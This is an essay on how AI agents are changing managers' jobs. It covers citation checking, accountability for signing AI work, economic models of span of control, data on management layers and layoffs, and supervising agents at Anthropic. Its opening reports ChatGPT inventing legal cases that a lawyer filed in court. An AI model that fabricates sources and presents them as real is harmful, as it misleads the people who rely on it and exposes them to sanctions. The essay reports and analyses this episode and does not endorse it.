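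Lijo's reasoning suggests that skipping the citation check is seldom sensible. Suppose a brief cites ten cases and looking them all up takes 20 minutes. If an invented case does the lawyer as much harm as losing 40 hours of work, through hearings, fines and lost clients, the check is worthwhile whenever more than 0.8% of such briefs contain one (20 minutes divided by 2,400). A lawyer would need great confidence in the AI to skip it. Schwartz had that confidence, because he told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, an excuse that is much harder to believe today.

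Software can check that cited cases exist, so a law firm could require this check before filing anything. But a real case may not support the argument that cites it, and someone has to read the case to find out. If lawyers skip the two minutes it takes to check that a case exists, it is hard to be confident that they spend the longer time needed to read it.

### Whether a signature keeps a person in the job

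LoDuca's name was on the filing because the court required an admitted lawyer to sign, although he had checked none of the citations. Checking work for mistakes is separate from being accountable for the ones that get through. AI may become better than people at checking much office work, as it already is at catching dangerous commands in Claude Code. But Wiles and colleagues point out that an AI system can't be accountable, because a company can't dock its pay and a court can't hold it liable. One manager told them that when AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology", but under the law the person will often still be responsible.

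Accountability could protect managers' and lawyers' jobs even as models improve, because it doesn't depend on an ability that AI lacks. Clients and regulators want someone they can question and punish, and that wish may grow as AI does more of the work. Accountability can also improve the checking. Wiles and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect others to judge their decisions. Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes.

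One objection is that punishment hasn't reliably made people check what they sign. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, decided that fines weren't deterring lawyers from filing invented citations, so she removed three lawyers from a case instead. Harsher penalties may work better, but a signature doesn't improve the work if the signer hasn't checked it.

A signatory who can't check the AI's work is in an even worse position. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. O'Donnell worries about the reverse, that organisations will blame AI for failures that people caused. Both kinds of misplaced blame become more likely when the person responsible for a decision doesn't control it. A manager who has to answer for thousands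 of decisions that AI made too quickly to follow may reasonably refuse to sign, or ask to be paid for the risk.

Accountability doesn't have to fall on an individual employee. A bank is responsible when its cash machine pays out the wrong amount, even though no clerk approves each withdrawal. An AI supplier could similarly guarantee its system's work and buy insurance against mistakes. Legislators can change laws that require a person's signature, and they would have a stronger reason to if evidence showed that the signer added only delay.

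Even where the rule still requires a human signature, one person could sign for the work of many. Someone can check about 17 briefs in an eight-hour day at 27 minutes each, but could sign hundreds without checking them.

The protection is strongest for lawyers, auditors and others whose licence the law requires, because an employer can't waive the requirement. Most managers have no such licence. When the finance manager approves the $400,000 marketing budget, the requirement to sign usually comes from the company's own rules. Many companies already let small purchases through without a signature, and they can raise the limit as they come to trust the AI.

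## What has happened to managers' jobs

Most of a manager's work is passing on information, coordinating people, checking and deciding. A finance manager, for example, tells the department what the board decided, gets marketing and payroll to send their figures on time, signs off the marketing budget, and chooses between a bigger campaign and a new office. At some companies, AI agents now do much of the informing and coordinating and part of the checking, while people still make most of the larger decisions.

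### What AI agents have taken over

Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* that agents can now gather updates, schedule meetings and track progress. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that chief executives learn things as fast as anyone on a team and no longer need "a translator". Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, said that mid-level managers can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people, and that software can now handle this.

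Neither of them offers a measurement, and both work for firms that stand to gain when companies adopt AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee at Anthropic, where staff use agents constantly, spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. A growing company tends to need more meetings anyway, but the figure is not evidence that agents have made coordination unnecessary.

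Checking has shifted to AI most in software, where AI reviewed more pull requests than people did at the company that He and colleagues studied. The best figures on who makes decisions come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. At those rates, a person would make 15 of the 50 decisions in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions.

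### Managers who solve the problems workers can't

In the theory of knowledge hierarchies, which the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers solve common problems and pass rare ones up to a manager. Managers are costly because they need more training and produce nothing themselves while they help, so a company adds them only if that is cheaper than teaching every worker to handle everything.

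Suppose each worker faces ten problems a day and gets stuck on two. A manager who spends half an hour on each question can answer 16 in an eight-hour day, which is enough for eight workers. The table shows how different uses of AI change the number of workers one manager can help.

| | Questions per worker per day | Time per question | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 30 minutes | 8 |
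| AI helps workers solve more problems | 1 | 30 minutes | 16 |
| AI helps the manager answer faster | 2 | 15 minutes | 16 |
| AI agents replace the workers but get stuck twice as often | 4 | 30 minutes | 4 |

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to a model of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). If AI agents can work alone but have fairly little knowledge, they do routine work, and people move into solving the problems the agents can't. If the agents have a great deal of knowledge, they take over the problem solving, and people move back into routine work. On this theory, AI could create work for human managers for some years and later take it away.

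The theory has some support. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) found that pharmaceutical companies, which faced new problems and high demand during the Covid-19 pandemic, added about 4% more layers of management than other firms. In Anthropic's research on its own engineers, one said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often", as the second row of the table predicts.

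But the theory assumes that workers know when they are stuck. An AI agent may hand in a wrong answer without asking for help, so the manager has to check all ten of its answers. At 15 minutes each, that takes two and a half hours a day, and one manager could supervise only three agents. AI that recognised its own mistakes would relieve managers of most of this checking, even if it solved no more problems than before.

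### The decisions that limit a manager's team

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a different limit on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Each worker takes up a share *c* of the manager's time:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the company has, and γ is how effectively AI cuts routine coordination. The remaining share, *f*, covers decisions that still need a person because the company can't cheaply try the alternatives first. Farach's example is a newsroom, where AI can draft routine briefs but an editor has to decide whether to run a contested story. The largest team a manager can lead is 1/c, and this limit approaches 1/f as AI improves.

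A manager who works 40 hours a week might spend five hours on each worker, four on routine coordination and one on such decisions.

| Routine hours per worker | Decision hours per worker | Largest team | Managers for 400 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

In this example, four-fifths of the managers would lose their jobs, but the other ten would keep theirs no matter how good AI became at coordination. If no decisions needed a person, there would be no limit on the size of the team.

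Farach assumes a value for *f* and says that nobody has measured it. The limit on team size also depends on each extra worker bringing more decisions. Choosing an advertising agency takes the finance manager about as long with a team of 40 as with a team of 8, and Farach accepts that a fixed duty like this doesn't by itself limit the team. AI could also reduce *f*, because testing replaces much of the judgement where a company can cheaply test several options, as AI agents did in safety research, though a company can't test an office in Brazil that way.

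Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues as evidence that such decisions are hard for AI. AI models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0% of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. Training and advice from earlier attempts raised the models' scores, so this weakness may not last.

Farach's model also implies that once AI has removed the routine work, the managers who earn most will be those who need the least time for the remaining decisions. With the model's illustrative numbers, a manager who needs one hour per worker instead of two could lead twice as many people and would earn about 57% more (2^0.65 ≈ 1.57). That result depends on a fixed rule for dividing each team's output between the manager and the workers, which real companies needn't follow.

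### Bigger teams, but not clearly fewer managers

According to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the average American manager has about 12 direct reports, nearly twice as many as in 2013, when the polling firm Gallup began tracking the number. The article credits the data to both Gallup and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A new AI engineering division at Meta has 50 employees per manager.

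If every manager's team grew from 6 to 12, a company with 1,000 front-line workers would need about 91 managers across all its layers instead of 200. The formula is roughly N/(S − 1), where N is the number of front-line workers and S is the number of people reporting to each manager. But the average can double while most teams stay the same size. For example, nine managers with 6 reports each and one with 66 also average 12. The rise in average team size began almost a decade before generative AI was in wide use.

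The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers counted about 8.9 million people in management occupations in May 2021, or 6.3% of jobs, and about 10.5 million in May 2023, or 6.9%. In this survey, managers' share of jobs rose while companies were talking about flatter structures. However, the bureau cautions against comparing years of the survey closely, and the figures predate capable AI agents. Some of the growth may also come from people who are called managers but supervise nobody, such as some managers of customer accounts.

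The workforce data firm Revelio Labs found 42% fewer job postings for middle managers at the end of 2024 than at the peak in spring 2022. But US job openings of every kind fell by 37% over the same period, from about 12 million to about 7.6 million. The two sources count openings differently, so the five-point difference is weak evidence of any special problem for middle managers. Before 2023, US firms that adopted more AI advertised for more managers.

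### Management layers after AI adoption

Ewens and Giroud provide the most direct test of whether AI removes layers of management. No public record shows how many layers a large company has, so they inferred the number from online résumés covering 2016 to 2023. If many people at a company move from job A to job B and few move back, B probably ranks above A. If people move in both directions, the two jobs probably belong to the same layer. They used an algorithm to apply this reasoning to more than 3,100 US public companies.

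Ewens and Giroud measured AI adoption by the number of AI jobs a company advertised, then compared each company with itself over time. Companies had fewer layers of hierarchy after adoption on all four versions of the measure. The results were significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%, and they call the tests under-powered because a company's number of layers seldom changes much.

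The consistent direction of the results is mildly convincing, but the number of layers is uncertain. The October 2025 text gives an average of ten layers per company, while Ewens and Giroud's abstract for a larger sample of 3,454 companies gives six. The finding about AI holds in both. A company that advertises for AI specialists may also be reorganizing for other reasons. Since the data end in 2023, they mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as demand-forecasting systems, and provide little evidence about agents that write reports and remind colleagues to send figures.

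Babina, Fedyk and two colleagues reached a similar result in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. As firms invested in AI, the share of junior workers rose and the shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. Generative AI may not have the same effect, because the recent payroll figures show that young workers' position has worsened in occupations exposed to it.

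Goldman cites a more recent survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which about 41% of 15,000 professionals said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. That figure is a share of employees, not companies, and many of them could work for the same large company. Despite the survey, Goldman describes the flattening as "far from mainstream" and says the biggest changes are concentrated in technology-minded companies.

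### Over-hiring, cost cutting and AI as an excuse

Many of the cuts began before AI could have done the managers' work. US interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to shrink. In March 2023, on the day GPT-4 was released, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would cut about 10,000 jobs, remove several layers of management and ask many managers to go back to doing the work themselves.

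Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave a similar order in September 2024, telling divisions to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15%. A 15% increase means about 13% fewer managers if the number of other staff stays the same. Jassy said he gave the order because Amazon had too many meetings and approvals. When Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs a year later, he attributed the cuts to company culture and said AI wasn't really the reason yet.

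Other companies do give AI as the reason, and critics suspect that some use it to hide other reasons. Announcing that AI has made managers unnecessary makes a chief executive sound forward-looking, rather than careless for having hired too many people. Lichtenberg calls AI "both the cause and justification" of larger teams.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20% of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that most of those who left were "measurers", meaning people in middle management, finance, legal work, internal auditing and revenue recognition. He said the company kept its "builders", such as engineers, and had a record number of vacancies. Record revenue makes financial distress an unlikely explanation for the cuts, but it doesn't show that AI now does the measurers' work well. If AI does, that is bad news for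 supervisors, because much of that work is checking.

If the excuse were true and AI had taken over the work of the managers who left, those who remain shouldn't be much busier. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports a Korn Ferry survey of more than 16,000 workers in 11 countries, in which 55% of managers said they were exhausted and 39% of employees felt disoriented for lack of managers. Lichtenberg also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human resources leaders thought managers were overwhelmed. InternetUA lists AI among the reasons for the cuts, along with lower costs, faster responses and less bureaucracy.

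These answers suggest that companies have often passed the departed managers' work to the remaining staff. They aren't conclusive, since introducing AI also creates extra work, and managers complained of overload before it arrived. Over-hiring and cost pressure seem to explain the cuts up to about 2024 better than AI does. AI is a more plausible cause of later cuts, but none of these figures separates its effect from those of other causes.

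### Supervisory work without the title

While companies cut management jobs, staff who don't manage anyone are taking on supervisory work. The most detailed account is *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

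Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", building tools that show what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Fortin's *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (2026) reports that meta-work has grown from 10%. One engineer likened handling the agents' requests to minding small children, who make as much fuss over an unopened juice box as over a cut finger. Managers have always had to decide which requests matter, and this engineer now does the same with requests from software.

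Fortin writes that the agents spend about 80% of an interactive session idle until a person answers, while Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes 80% of the delays to waiting for people. In a one-hour session with 20 minutes of delays, the agents would wait 48 minutes by Fortin's account and 16 by Quiroz-Gutierrez's. Both accounts suggest that human attention limits what the agents get done. But an idle agent costs little, so the waiting doesn't show that the company needs more supervisors.

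Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than most companies do, so its experience is at best an early sign of what may happen elsewhere. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on earlier tools and found a shift in the opposite direction. Software developers with AI spent less time on project management and more on technical work, and traditional companies often changed their organization very little. This may be because assistants that suggest code help developers write it, while agents deliver finished work for developers to check.

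Supervising agents also seems to depend more on knowing the subject than on having a background in management. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, sessions by people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task reached verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. People in management occupations had the highest success rate on coding tasks, slightly above software engineers. They may be good at delegating, but Anthropic points out that they may also be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success. Experts also had more to read, since one instruction from an expert typically produced about 3,200 words (13 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute), compared with 600 for a novice.

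An analyst who directs five agents does some of what a team leader used to do, but may have no say over budgets or hiring and may not earn a manager's salary. Hiring managers at Anthropic put more weight on autonomy and judgement than they used to, and less on technical expertise. If ordinary staff can check the agents' work, a company can increase supervision while employing fewer people whose main job is to supervise.

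The managers who remain may spend more of their time on people. Lin (2026), *'Shock absorbers'*, cites a Korn Ferry survey of more than 1,300 leaders, 66% of whom expected managers to spend more time helping their teams through change than overseeing daily work. Teams need plenty of this help. Lin also cites a Gallup finding that only 25% of US workers have heard a clear plan. But much of the need comes from the introduction of AI itself, and it may shrink once a company's staff are used to working with agents.
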